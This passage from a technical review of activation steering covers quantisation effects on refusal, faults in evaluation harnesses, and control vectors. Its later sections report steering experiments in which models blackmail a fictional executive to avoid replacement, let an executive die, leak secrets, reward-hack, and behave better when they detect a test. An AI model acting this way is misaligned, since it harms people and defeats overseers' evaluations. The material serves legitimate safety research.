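The unsteered baselines changed more noticeably. NF4 raised mean toxicity by 12% in Granite and by 8% in Gemma, although Gemma's rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests. NF4 also made the text slightly more repetitive, which may explain part of the increase. INT8 had no significant effect on toxicity or repetition.

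Granite's toxicity increase of about 0.026 is small compared with the effect of steering at strength 3, which lowers toxicity by more than 0.16. At strength 1, the ordinary vector lowers it by only about 0.09, so a researcher who compared the steered NF4 model with the full-precision baseline would underestimate the effect by more than a quarter.

### Why a preserved refusal direction may not preserve refusal

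Several studies have compared how models refuse harmful requests before and after quantisation. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed a refusal direction in chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B by subtracting mean activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. They recomputed it after quantising the models with LLM.int8() or AWQ, and after pruning them, which sets some of their weights to zero.

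Chhabra and Khalili compared the refusal direction in compressed models with the one in the original models. The cosine similarity was 0.990 to 0.996 for the quantised models and 0.34 to 0.90 for the pruned ones. In compressed versions of Llama-2-7B, removing the direction still made the model comply with more harmful requests, and adding it still made the model refuse harmless ones. They report similar results for Llama-3-8B without giving the figures. The size of these effects is uncertain because they used 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions both to choose the direction and to test it.

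One paper suggests that quantised models remain safe because their refusal direction survives quantisation. However, its main tests of resistance to attacks cover only the original and pruned models, and later results from quantised models are evidence against this explanation.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and storage format, covering six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points, although the quality of ordinary replies stayed roughly the same or improved. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell by 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ. Yet the cosine similarity between the refusal directions before and after quantisation was above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ version.

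The size of the drop depends on the scoring method. With labels from a judge model, the largest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. These changes are still large enough to show that preserving a direction does not guarantee preserving behaviour.

Quantisation could stop a model from refusing harmful prompts without changing the refusal direction, if it shifts the activations for harmful and harmless prompts by the same amount. Suppose harmful prompts lie at 6 along the refusal direction and harmless ones at 1, and the model refuses anything above 5. If rounding lowers both by 2, the harmful prompts move to 4 and the harmless ones to −1. The difference is still 5 and points the same way, so the cosine between the old and new directions is 1, but the model no longer refuses the harmful prompts. Adding the direction would still increase refusal, but from a lower baseline.

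Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, looked for activation shifts along the refusal direction in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Standard 4-bit rounding caused such shifts in the two models whose refusal behaviour had changed. But activations also shifted in other versions whose behaviour had not changed, so a shift along this direction doesn't predict whether the model's behaviour will change.

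Two models changed behaviour at 4 bits, in opposite directions. On prompts designed to get around refusal, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits, a fall of about 10 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). When Kaya started Qwen2.5-3B's reply with the first few words of a compliant answer, the model continued into harmful content 6.2 points more often at 4 bits, according to a judge model (interval 2.8 to 9.8). Labels by a human gave an estimate of 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4). Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

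Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would shift refusal in the same way. Shuffled copies of the rounding error and random errors of equal size moved refusal by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the actual rounding error reversed its effect, and scaling the error changed the effect roughly in proportion. The shifts therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors. A different 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, run with other software, left refusal unchanged in both models.

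A result from one 4-bit version of a model may not apply to another. Kadadekar reports that the AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B had a refusal rate 23 points lower than the original, while the standard 4-bit version that Kaya tested complied with fewer requests. The two studies used different prompts and quantisation methods, so their results don't contradict each other, but knowing only that a Llama model is 4-bit isn't enough to predict whether it will refuse more or less often.

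In Kaya's tests, 8-bit versions were much closer to the originals. The judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but almost as many verdicts flipped one way as the other, and none of the overall rates changed significantly. It is therefore useful to add an 8-bit run to a comparison between 4 and 16 bits, since it shows how many verdicts flip even when the overall rate doesn't change significantly.

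Neither Kaya nor Kadadekar steered activations, so their results concern baseline behaviour. Bhandari and Wade originally planned to steer refusal but dropped it, so the largest steering comparison doesn't cover the behaviour for which other studies found some of the largest baseline shifts.

### What researchers have yet to compare

None of these studies reports an intervention effect that appeared at low precision and then vanished or reversed at higher precision. However, they were poorly suited to finding one, because they studied behaviours that researchers had already steered successfully in unquantised models. An effect caused by rounding would be more likely to appear in an experiment that started at 4 bits and tested for new effects. The researcher would have to repeat that experiment at reference precision to check whether rounding had caused the effect.

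Makarov moved steering maps from high precision to low. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, does partly the reverse. It uses behavioural labels from NF4 models to estimate directions, which it then applies to the original BF16 model. A more direct test would compute a vector from a 4-bit model's activations and apply it unchanged at reference precision.

The steering comparisons also stop at 9 billion parameters, so they don't cover the 70-billion-parameter models for which researchers most need quantisation. Makarov used models smaller than 6.7 billion parameters, the size at which Dettmers and colleagues found outliers in every layer. Larger models may tolerate rounding better, but these experiments don't show that their steering vectors do too.

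Both steering preprints used a single software library for quantisation. Bhandari and Wade list GPTQ, AWQ and quantised activations as untested. The small refusal experiment by Chhabra and Khalili is some evidence that interventions still work with AWQ. Rounding activations to 4 bits could be a more serious problem, because it can alter the steering vector after the researcher has added it.

The results also concern directions computed from differences between mean activations, but many researchers steer with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent each activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Such a feature is usually active only above a threshold, so a small rounding error could switch it on or off. Averaging over contrast pairs wouldn't prevent this, because the switching happens separately on each prompt. A study could measure it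 by running the same autoencoder on activations from both precisions and counting how often each feature is active at one precision but not the other.

These comparisons also omit self-reports, in which a model describes its own internal state. Sentiment and toxicity have established classifiers, whose scores rarely change much when the wording changes slightly. A self-report may depend on a single word, such as yes or no, and rounding can change that word when two tokens are nearly tied. Researchers would need to measure how often self-reports change between precisions without steering before attributing any difference to steering.

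## How can the evaluation harness create or hide an effect?

The evaluation harness is the code that formats the prompts, runs the model, extracts the answers and scores them. It can create an effect by making more mistakes on steered replies than on unsteered ones. It can hide an effect by failing to apply the vector, or by using a score that the vector can't influence. Mistakes equally common in both conditions mostly cancel when the researcher subtracts the baseline. But steering often changes the length, format and coherence of replies, and all three affect how often the harness makes mistakes.

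### From the prompt to the score

A researcher might steer a chat model towards cheerfulness and then test whether it can still do arithmetic. The prompt is "Tom has 3 boxes of 14 pencils. How many pencils does he have?" The steered model replies, "What a lovely collection! Tom has 42 pencils, plenty to share with his 5 friends!" The answer is correct, but a parser that takes the last number in the reply will return 5, so the harness will mark the answer wrong. Other stages of the evaluation can also introduce errors.

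| Stage | Possible fault | Symptom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat template | The harness omits the marker that opens the model's turn | Low scores at every steering strength |
| Tokenisation | The template and the tokeniser each add a start-of-text token | Small differences from published scores |
| Padding | The hook steers a padding token instead of the last word | Steering works on single prompts but not in batches |
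| Hook | The hook stays active after the steered run | The baseline depends on the order of the runs |
| Generation | Steered and unsteered runs use different software or settings | An apparent effect at α = 0 |
| Stopping | The token limit cuts replies short | Scores change when the limit is raised |
| Extraction | The parser returns 5 instead of 42 | Correct replies count as wrong |
| Scoring | A classifier gives gibberish a positive label | Scores rise as the replies become unreadable |
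| Aggregation | The harness drops failed replies | The average holds steady while the number of replies falls |

The template matters a great deal when the harness reads answers from token probabilities. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored Qwen3-14B in four ways on the same 1,000 MMLU questions. Three of them gave 75.2% to 77.2%. The fourth compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position after a chat template and gave 21.1%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. This method works only if the reply begins with a letter, which the template didn't guarantee. The same mismatch changed the score by 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so a harness that works for one model can fail on another. It can also fail on a steered version of the same model, because if steering makes the replies begin with "Happy to help!", the probabilities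 at the first position no longer measure the choice of answer.

Software that passes prompts to a model can also alter them. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three models of about 1 billion parameters through five frameworks under greedy decoding. LangChain used the same weights and generation code as a direct call to the model but added its own prompt formatting, and Llama-3.2-1B's scores changed by an average of 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. Masoudian and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Biderman and others, in which a new version of a widely used evaluation harness gave the same models different scores on the same benchmarks.

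Differences between inference engines, the programs that run a trained model, can be even larger. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five engines with the standard Hugging Face transformers library, using the same prompts, 16-bit precision and greedy decoding throughout. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K in transformers and about 78% in three of the engines, but 73.5% in LMDeploy and 61.9% in Ollama. Pape and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to engines' different default settings and partly to numerical differences. If a researcher steered this model in transformers, where the activations are easy to access, and ran the baseline in a faster engine, the software alone could produce an apparent effect of up to 16.6 points.

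### Does the vector reach the right place?

Researchers usually add the vector with a hook, a function that the software calls each time a chosen layer finishes. With the attention cache in use, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and then each new token in its own pass. So a hook set to steer the last position steers the final prompt token once and then every generated token fed back into the model. A hook set to steer position 20 works on the prompt, but later passes contain only one position, and on those passes the hook either does nothing or crashes.

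Padding causes a similar problem. To run prompts of different lengths together, the harness adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If it adds them on the right, the last position in a short prompt holds padding, and steering it leaves the answer unchanged. Layer numbering is another common source of mistakes. In the transformers library, the list of recorded activations starts with the token vectors that enter the first layer, but the list of layers starts with the first layer. Entry 14 in the list of activations is therefore the output of entry 13 in the list of layers. Someone who overlooks this will add the vector one layer too late, and since neighbouring layers have similar activations, the only symptom may be a slightly weaker effect.

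Caching can also bypass the hook. Some engines save results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. Pape and colleagues list this among the causes of numerical differences between engines. Reuse could do more harm in a steering experiment, because if a steered run reuses results from an unsteered run, the vector is not added at those positions.

Bhandari and Wade planned to use MMLU to measure how much steering damaged the model's abilities, but accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength. They steered only the last position and read each MMLU answer from a single pass over the question, so the model received the vector only once. On GSM8K, it receives the vector again with each new token as it writes out a solution. When they steered all positions as a check, MMLU accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. They made GSM8K their main test instead and recorded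 the change as a deviation from their registered plan.

Steering all positions shows that MMLU can detect damage. Without this check, the flat line would have looked like evidence that steering was harmless. But the check doesn't show that the last-position hook was working during the MMLU runs, since a hook that steered padding would have produced the same flat line. Comparing the last-position logits with and without the vector would test this, because a working hook should change them at least slightly, even if the chosen letter stays the same.

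### When the parser misses correct answers

After the model replies, the harness has to extract the answer from the text. Verma used three extraction rules to score the same saved set of Qwen3-8B replies to 1,319 GSM8K problems. Taking the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 90.4%, and taking the number after a "####" marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%, because it sometimes picked up intermediate results.

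Other researchers have found gaps of similar size. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the extraction filter, and one 16-bit model's GSM8K accuracy went from 0.232 to 0.566. In *AuditKIT* (2026), Llama-2-13B-chat's score on 100 sentiment questions rose from 58% to 91% once the harness extracted the label from each reply.

Parsing errors distort an intervention's measured effect when they are more common in one condition than in the other. Suppose a model solves 86% of problems without steering and 83% with it. If the parser misses 10% of the correct answers in both conditions, the measured scores are 77.4% and 74.7%, and the loss appears to be 2.7 points instead of 3. If it misses 2% without steering and 10% with it, the scores are 84.3% and 74.7%, and the loss appears to be 9.6 points.

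Bhandari and Wade's sentiment experiment had a fault of this kind. Their original GSM8K parser missed answers in replies that simply ended with a number. When they corrected it and rescored the saved replies, 1,644 scores changed, all from wrong to right. If each of the 45 runs covered six steering strengths with 200 problems each, that is about 3% of the answers, which is comparable to the 2 to 5 point drop in accuracy that steering itself caused at FP16.

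The fault also excluded one Llama run from the analysis, because its accuracy loss with the old parser exceeded the 0.10 limit at every target. The run passed with the new parser. Since the correction could only add correct answers, the measured accuracy loss could fall only if the old parser had missed more correct answers with steering than without.

Parser errors can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, Nguyen multiplied the activations of 38 neurons in Gemma-3-4B to make the model go along more readily with false information in its prompts. At high strengths, the model started writing out its choice in words instead of giving a letter. The parser counted every such reply as non-compliance, which made the model appear more resistant to the false information. When Nguyen matched the written answers to the options, he found that compliance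 had increased.

### Token limits and failed replies

Harnesses limit the number of tokens a model can generate, so a reply may end before it reaches the answer. Verma changed only this limit when testing Qwen3-8B on GSM8K.

| Token limit | Replies cut short | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

In a separate run with the model's reasoning mode switched on, the reasoning used up all 256 tokens, and accuracy was 8.4%.

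An output token limit that is adequate at baseline can be too low for the steered model. Bhandari and Wade allowed 512 tokens for each GSM8K solution. When they steered towards longer reasoning, some of the accuracy loss may have come from solutions that were cut off at the limit. Raising the limit and measuring how much the loss shrinks would show how much of it came from these solutions.

The limit can also exaggerate an intervention's effect. In another test, Nguyen measured how often the model complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. With replies limited to 256 tokens, scaling the neurons raised the share of harmful replies by 6.2 percentage points. With a limit of 5,000, the increase was 3.0 points and no longer statistically significant. The unscaled model often wrote a long disclaimer before the harmful content, so the short limit cut off its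 replies while they still looked safe. Scaling shortened the disclaimers, so the harmful content appeared within the limit. Scaling did make the replies more specific and easier to act on, but the short limit made this look like an increase in how often the model complied.

Dropping failed replies can bias the comparison, because steering affects which replies fail. Say an unsteered model solves 170 of 200 problems, or 85%. With steering, 40 replies are gibberish and 136 of the other 160 are correct. If the researcher drops the gibberish, accuracy is still 85%, so steering seems harmless. Counting the gibberish as wrong gives 68%, a loss of 17 points. Bhandari and Wade counted unfinished and unreadable solutions as wrong and reported the failure rate separately.

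Reply length is harder to handle because a reply that never ends has no length to record. Suppose five steered replies would run to 300, 400, 500, 2,500 and 3,000 tokens, and the limit is 2,048. The true mean is 1,340, but the three completed replies have a mean and median of 400. If the researcher records the other two as "2,048 or more", the median of all five is 500, which is correct because the median depends only on the order of the values. This works as long as fewer than half the replies reach the limit and those that do would eventually have ended. The researcher still needs the failure rate to account for replies stuck in a loop.

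### Matching effects at the point of collapse

The matched-effect comparison has its own risk, because the strength at which the effects match may be one at which the model has stopped working. In the reasoning-length experiment, Bhandari and Wade measured the median length of the replies that ended normally and recorded zero if every reply failed. Their program then found the value farthest from the baseline and set the target partway towards it:

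target = baseline + f × (extreme − baseline)

where f was usually 0.5. One Qwen run had a median of 203 tokens without steering and 258 at a strength of 40. With 258 as the extreme, the target is about 230 tokens. But suppose that at a strength of 60 every reply fails. The recorded zero is now farther from the baseline than 258 is, so the target becomes 101.5 tokens, even though the vector is meant to make replies longer. Drawing a straight line between 258 at strength 40 and zero at strength 60, the program would find this target at a strength of about 52. The model may never produce replies of that length at any strength.

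This happened in three of the four models. Where fewer than 5% of replies failed at the steering strengths on either side of the target, steering lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 0.080. Where at least 30% failed, the average loss was 0.529. The larger figure mostly measures the model's collapse, so treating it as the effect of longer reasoning would greatly overstate that effect. The exact grouping is a little unclear because the paper also states that every halfway target in all 60 runs fell on the edge of collapse, which would leave no halfway targets in the low-failure group.

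Bhandari and Wade corrected the rule by excluding every strength at which more than 10% of replies failed and choosing the extreme from the rest. At FP16, the accuracy loss at the new targets was 0.006 for Qwen, 0.021 for Gemma and 0.023 for Mistral. These figures are rough because the program had used the old rule to select where to measure accuracy. For Qwen and Gemma, the new targets were two to four steps from the nearest measurement.

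This correction leaves out failed runs only when choosing the target. It keeps their accuracy scores and reports their failure rates, so the damage remains visible.

### How model judges score steered text

Many behaviours have no single correct answer to extract, so researchers ask another language model to rate the replies. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, steered two Gemma-2 models to work concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge into their replies to ordinary instructions. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave each reply a score of 0, 1 or 2 on three questions:

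- Concept: does the reply clearly include the concept?
- Instruction: is it related to the instruction?
- Fluency: does it read naturally?

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues use separate questions because a judge that gave a single rating usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the reply followed the instruction.

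Incoherent text can score well on the first two questions because the judge is instructed to ignore coherence when answering them. For example, a steered model asked for tips on healthy eating might write "bridge eat Golden Gate vegetables bridge healthy bridge". The judge could give this 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 0 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those scores is 0, while the arithmetic mean is 1.33 out of 2.

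The harness can also create an apparent effect by averaging each score over replies before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one reply scores 2, 2 and 0 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another scores 0, 2 and 2. Both replies fail, each with a harmonic mean of 0. But if the harness first averages each score over the two replies, it gets 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

AxBench's overall score doesn't show why a method did badly. Prompting the model scored 0.894 on average, while steering vectors computed from mean differences scored 0.239. Those vectors could have failed to introduce the concept, or introduced it at the expense of everything else. The separate scores show that replies became less relevant to the instruction as steering strength increased.

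Classifiers can make the same mistake, with no fluency question to reveal it. Bhandari and Wade used a sentiment classifier that labels every text as positive, neutral or negative. It has no label for gibberish, so a reply that repeats "wonderful" fifty times would probably count as positive.

### Checking a judge against human labels

Researchers check a judge by having people label a sample of the same replies. For AxBench, five people each rated 30 steered replies. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.58 between the judge's scores and the human ratings, and 0.57 among the human raters. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but correlations this low mean that individual ratings are noisy. Averaging over hundreds of replies reduces random noise but doesn't remove a consistent bias towards one kind of steered text.

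A judge can agree well with people overall and still distort the effect. Let p be the true share of replies that show a behaviour, s the share of those that the judge recognises, and t the share of the other replies that it correctly rejects. The judge will report a rate of

s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

Suppose a judge correctly labels a fraction s of the replies that show the behaviour and a fraction t of those that don't. If s and t are the same with and without steering, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by s + t − 1. With s = 0.90 and t = 0.95, a 20-point effect is measured as 17 points. The judge can also create an effect if steering makes the text messier and t falls to 0.80 while s stays the same. If 10% of replies show the behaviour in both conditions, the judge labels 13.5% as showing it without steering and 27% with steering, so steering appears to have a 13.5-point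 effect when it has none.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the judge that decided whether models had complied with harmful requests was less accurate in some conditions than in others. It agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies, and all five of its errors were safe replies that it had counted as compliant. The raters also found that 4 of the 67 replies the judge had flagged were incoherent. The discrepancy was much larger after a random direction was removed from RWKV-6, a recurrent language model. The judge put compliance at 32.3%, but the raters found it in only 1 of 17 replies. Removing the direction under study gave 60.7% compliance by human count, so the judge's errors had understated the difference between that direction and a random one. Seventeen replies is a small sample, but the 95% interval for the raters' result, about 1% to 27%, still lies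 below the judge's figure.

Human checks therefore need enough replies from each condition. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared the judge with one human annotator on 50 replies and found moderately strong agreement (an intraclass correlation of about 0.70), but 50 replies are too few to show whether the judge's errors differ between conditions. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) had three people compare 200 steered replies with their unsteered counterparts and decide whether the steered one showed the target reasoning strategy more clearly. The judge agreed with them in 82% of cases, from 75% for planning to 85% for two other strategies.

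If only 3% of replies show a behaviour, a judge that never detects it is still right 97% of the time. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by sampling extra replies from each label the judge had assigned, and by reporting for each label how many of the judge's decisions were correct and how many cases it missed. The judge's overall accuracy of 94% was measured on this balanced sample and may differ from its accuracy on all replies. Only one annotator checked the judge's labels, following the same instructions as the judge.

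### Testing the harness

A harness with the hook installed and α set to 0 must reproduce the untouched model. Adding 0 × v leaves h unchanged, so the logits should be identical on the same hardware and with the same batches. Exact agreement is a realistic standard, since Hugging Face's wrapper gave exactly the same scores as a direct call to the model in tests by Masoudian and colleagues. A mismatch points to a different template, engine or number format. The researcher should also repeat the unsteered run after a steered one, to catch a hook that is still active. In an experiment like Nguyen's, which multiplies activations instead of adding to them, the neutral setting is 1.

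A hook that never runs also passes this test, so the researcher must also confirm that a known strong intervention has a measurable effect. The researcher can record the residual stream before and after the hook and check that, apart from rounding, it has changed by αv at the intended positions and nowhere else. Running the same prompts singly and in a batch will reveal padding faults. A very large α should turn the replies to nonsense and lower every score meant to measure the model's abilities. If a score doesn't change, it can't show that a weaker intervention is harmless.

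A researcher can test the parser and the judge without running the model under study by writing replies whose scores are obvious, such as "42", "$42.00", a correct answer followed by another number, a refusal, a sentence that breaks off, and an empty reply. The set should also include very strange replies, because at high steering strengths Bhandari and Wade's corrected parser crashed on values it couldn't represent as ordinary numbers.

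Published scores provide an outside check on the unsteered model. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compares 18 results from its own harness with those reported by the models' developers. The median difference was about two points, but two programming results differed by about 13 points because the developers had generated or processed the replies differently. A check like this can catch a badly wrong template but can't validate an effect of two points.

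Someone has to read the replies whose scores changed between parsers or between steered and unsteered runs, preferably without knowing which condition each reply came from. Bhandari and Wade reviewed all 1,644 changed scores and approved every correction. They could do this because they had saved the full replies, which also let them rescore everything without rerunning the models. The language-model comparison in *AuditKIT* kept only the totals, so a paired test was no longer possible.

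Checking only the replies whose scores changed misses those that both parsers got wrong, so the sample should also include replies whose scores stayed the same. If a reader finds no errors in 60 randomly chosen replies, the true error rate is probably below 5%, since the chance of finding none at a 5% error rate is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Some faults are visible only in the text of the replies. Nguyen found the token-limit problem while labelling jailbreak replies by hand, after noticing that some of the "safe" ones seemed to stop just before the harmful part.

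## Is the effect specific to the chosen direction?

A steering vector can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concept it is named after. Suppose a vector computed from friendly and unfriendly texts raises the share of friendly replies by 15 percentage points. The friendly texts may also have been less formal, and the informality may have caused the rise. Or the unsteered model may have been so close to giving a friendly reply on many prompts that adding almost any vector of that size would have produced one.

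Researchers can't identify the vector responsible from the replies alone. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that many different interventions at a single layer produce indistinguishable behaviour. For example, if the later layers ignore some direction w, adding v + w gives the same replies as adding v, even though the two may point in quite different directions. But researchers can test whether vectors that don't represent the concept have the same effect.

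### Random noise and unrelated contrasts

Researchers use two kinds of comparison vector. To make one from random noise, they draw every coordinate from a bell curve, which gives a vector g, and rescale it to the length of the target vector:

r = ‖v‖ × g/‖g‖

The film-review vector (3, 4) has length 5. If the random draw is (−1.2, 0.5), which has length 1.3, scaling it to length 5 gives a comparison vector of about (−4.6, 1.9).

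An unrelated contrast is a steering vector for something irrelevant, such as whether a book is on the top or bottom shelf. The researcher computes it from as many contrast pairs as the target vector, so that it is no noisier. The researcher also reads the activations at the same token position and rescales the vector to the same length.

Researchers should add every comparison vector at the same layer and token positions as the target vector, at the same strengths and on the same evaluation prompts. This is harder when they steer several layers at once. In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) found that the norm of the residual stream in an unsteered 4-billion-parameter Qwen model grew from 2.1 at the first layer to 84.7 at the last. Vectors taken from different layers can differ in norm just as much, so each layer needs its own rescaling.

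Even vectors of equal length can accumulate differently across layers. Twelve vectors of length 1 that point the same way add up to a vector of length 12, whereas twelve independent random ones are nearly at right angles to one another, so their sum has a length of only about √12 ≈ 3.5. Using the same random direction at every layer avoids this difference.

### The rank test

With enough comparison vectors, a researcher can calculate how surprising the target's effect is. If the target vector were no different from 19 comparison vectors, it would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking by effect. It would come first with probability 1/20, so a target that beats all 19 has a one-sided p-value of 0.05. In general,

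p = (1 + b)/(K + 1)

where K is the number of comparison vectors and b is the number whose effect is at least as large as the target's.

| Comparison vectors | At least as strong as the target | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 4 | 0.05 |

Using more prompts can't make up for having too few comparison vectors. A researcher who tests three random vectors on ten thousand prompts will measure their effects very precisely, but the p-value can't fall below 0.25. With nineteen vectors it can fall to 0.05, and testing each on 200 prompts takes 3,800 steered replies, which is feasible for a small model. A vector that is both added and subtracted still counts as one, since the two effects are related.

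The test is fair only if every vector goes through the same search. A researcher who searches 32 layers for the one where the target vector works best, then tries the comparison vectors only at that layer, gives the target an advantage. The final measurements should use held-out prompts.

The conclusion also depends on which vectors the target is ranked against. If the target outranks 19 random vectors, it has more influence than an arbitrary direction, but this is an easy test to pass, and outranking 19 vectors from unrelated contrasts is harder.

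### A book on a shelf

Anthropic has used steering to check whether its Claude models behave well only because they recognise that they are being tested. The researchers weaken this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, and see whether the model behaves worse. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes such experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with vectors from contrast pairs and from sparse autoencoders. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, a report that accompanies a new model, on an experiment in which random controls and the other vectors had "substantially smaller effects" than the vector that increased misaligned behaviour.

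In 2026, the Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated the experiment on the open-weight model GLM-5 and got a different result. Smith's news article about the work, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, is labelled as AI-generated, so its details deserve some caution.

The team copied the method in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. For each contrast, it computed a steering vector for every layer and steered all layers at once. It used Anthropic's own contrast pairs, most of which pair a description of an evaluation with a description of real deployment. To check that steering hadn't badly damaged the model, the team ran MATH, a set of competition problems, and BFCL, a test of how well models call software tools.

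The main test was a blackmail scenario that Anthropic had also used. The model works as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. It can then use the affair to threaten him.

One comparison vector came from the sentences "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf". It changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector labelled hua_et_al, which came from the contrast between evaluation and deployment. Steering GLM-5 towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, it didn't blackmail and often wrote that it was in an evaluation. For some vectors, the effect changed direction as steering strength increased.

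The team also tried two vectors meant to change what the model believes a test is for, such as measuring capability instead of safety. In preliminary results, these vectors were at least as effective as those meant to reduce evaluation awareness.

If a shelf vector can change blackmail behaviour this much, the size of an effect is poor evidence that a vector worked by changing evaluation awareness. The team still believes that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming, in which a model behaves better because it has noticed the test. It recommends more work on unrelated vectors before anyone relies on safety claims based on steering.

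The shelf result is compatible with this view, because the vector changed evaluation awareness as well as blackmail, and GLM-5 did not blackmail anyone under the steering that made it mention an evaluation. The shelf vector may therefore have worked by making the model more or less suspicious that it was being evaluated, even though the sentences used to build the vector mention only a book.

This explanation fits less easily with the finding that a single vector could make GLM-5 both mention evaluations less often and misbehave less often in the replies that didn't mention one. If steering had simply removed the model's suspicion that it was being evaluated, those replies should have contained more misbehaviour. But steering may only have stopped the model from voicing its suspicion. Suspicious, well-behaved replies would then have been counted among those that didn't mention an evaluation,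 lowering their rate of misbehaviour.

Smith doesn't report the number format in which the team ran GLM-5, so it is unclear whether these results describe the model at reference precision. Smith also omits the number of runs per setting, which determines how precise "about as much" is. With 50 runs per setting, for example, the 95% interval for the difference between two blackmail rates near 50% would extend about 20 points either side, so two effects could look equal and still differ considerably. The rank test also requires the number of unrelated vectors the team tried, which Smith doesn't report.

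### Where comparison vectors did little

In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B to explain things by analogy. Xu computed the vector from requests such as "Explain [concept] using an analogy" and requests for a technical explanation. A judge model scored the replies to 300 held-out prompts from 1 to 5 on analogy quality, fluency and relevance, and Xu combined the three scores with a harmonic mean. The average combined score was 3.22 without steering and 3.94 with the analogy vector. With random vectors of the same length, the average stayed at about 3.22 at every strength from 0 to 2.

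The standard error of each average was at most 0.06, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the difference. But Xu doesn't state how many random vectors the control included, and reports no results for a vector built from an unrelated contrast. A vector for "explain this using a table", for example, would have shown whether any instruction about style raises the score.

Random vectors may have had so little effect partly because of the outcome being measured. A model has to write several connected sentences to produce a good analogy, which is unlikely to happen by accident. In the blackmail scenario, the model chooses between a few courses of action, so a small disturbance may be enough to change its choice.

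Deng's test measured token probabilities instead of behaviour. Deng added three vectors at once to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model while keeping the activations at their original length. For each vector, Deng had already identified the 50 tokens whose logits rose most when that vector was added alone. Deng then counted on how many of 50 prompts the combined steering made those tokens more likely. On average, the target vectors did this on about 77% of prompts and random vectors of the same length on about 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

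Individual results varied widely around the averages. Those for the random vectors ranged from 10% to 76%, and two of the six results for the target vectors, 58% and 70%, fell within that range. With only three random seeds, the rank test couldn't have given a p-value below 0.25. Deng also chose the tokens by their response to the target vectors, which gave those vectors an advantage.

### Steering towards automated grading

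*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a research update from September 2026, reports effects on several kinds of behaviour. The team computed a vector for Qwen3.6-27B from 270 contrast pairs. One half of each pair told the model that a script would check its answer, and the other half that a person would evaluate it. Adding the vector at layer 36, at every token position, made the model more willing to let an executive die in one fictional scenario and to leak company secrets in another. It also made the model repeat common misconceptions more often on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests for this. But in the blackmail scenario, steering towards automated grading made the model behave slightly better.

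The original experiments tested a vector that steers towards automated grading at positive strengths, but didn't compare it with a random or unrelated vector. In the comments, readers asked for unrelated contrasts, such as top versus bottom shelves, and the team agreed that it should run them. One reader rebuilt the vector's components from 48 tasks and repeated several of the tests, adding a single random vector of matched length.

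| Outcome | Vector | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murder rate | Grading | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| | Random | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Leaking rate | Grading | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| | Random | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Reward-hacking gap | Grading | 5 | 13 | 23 | 32 |
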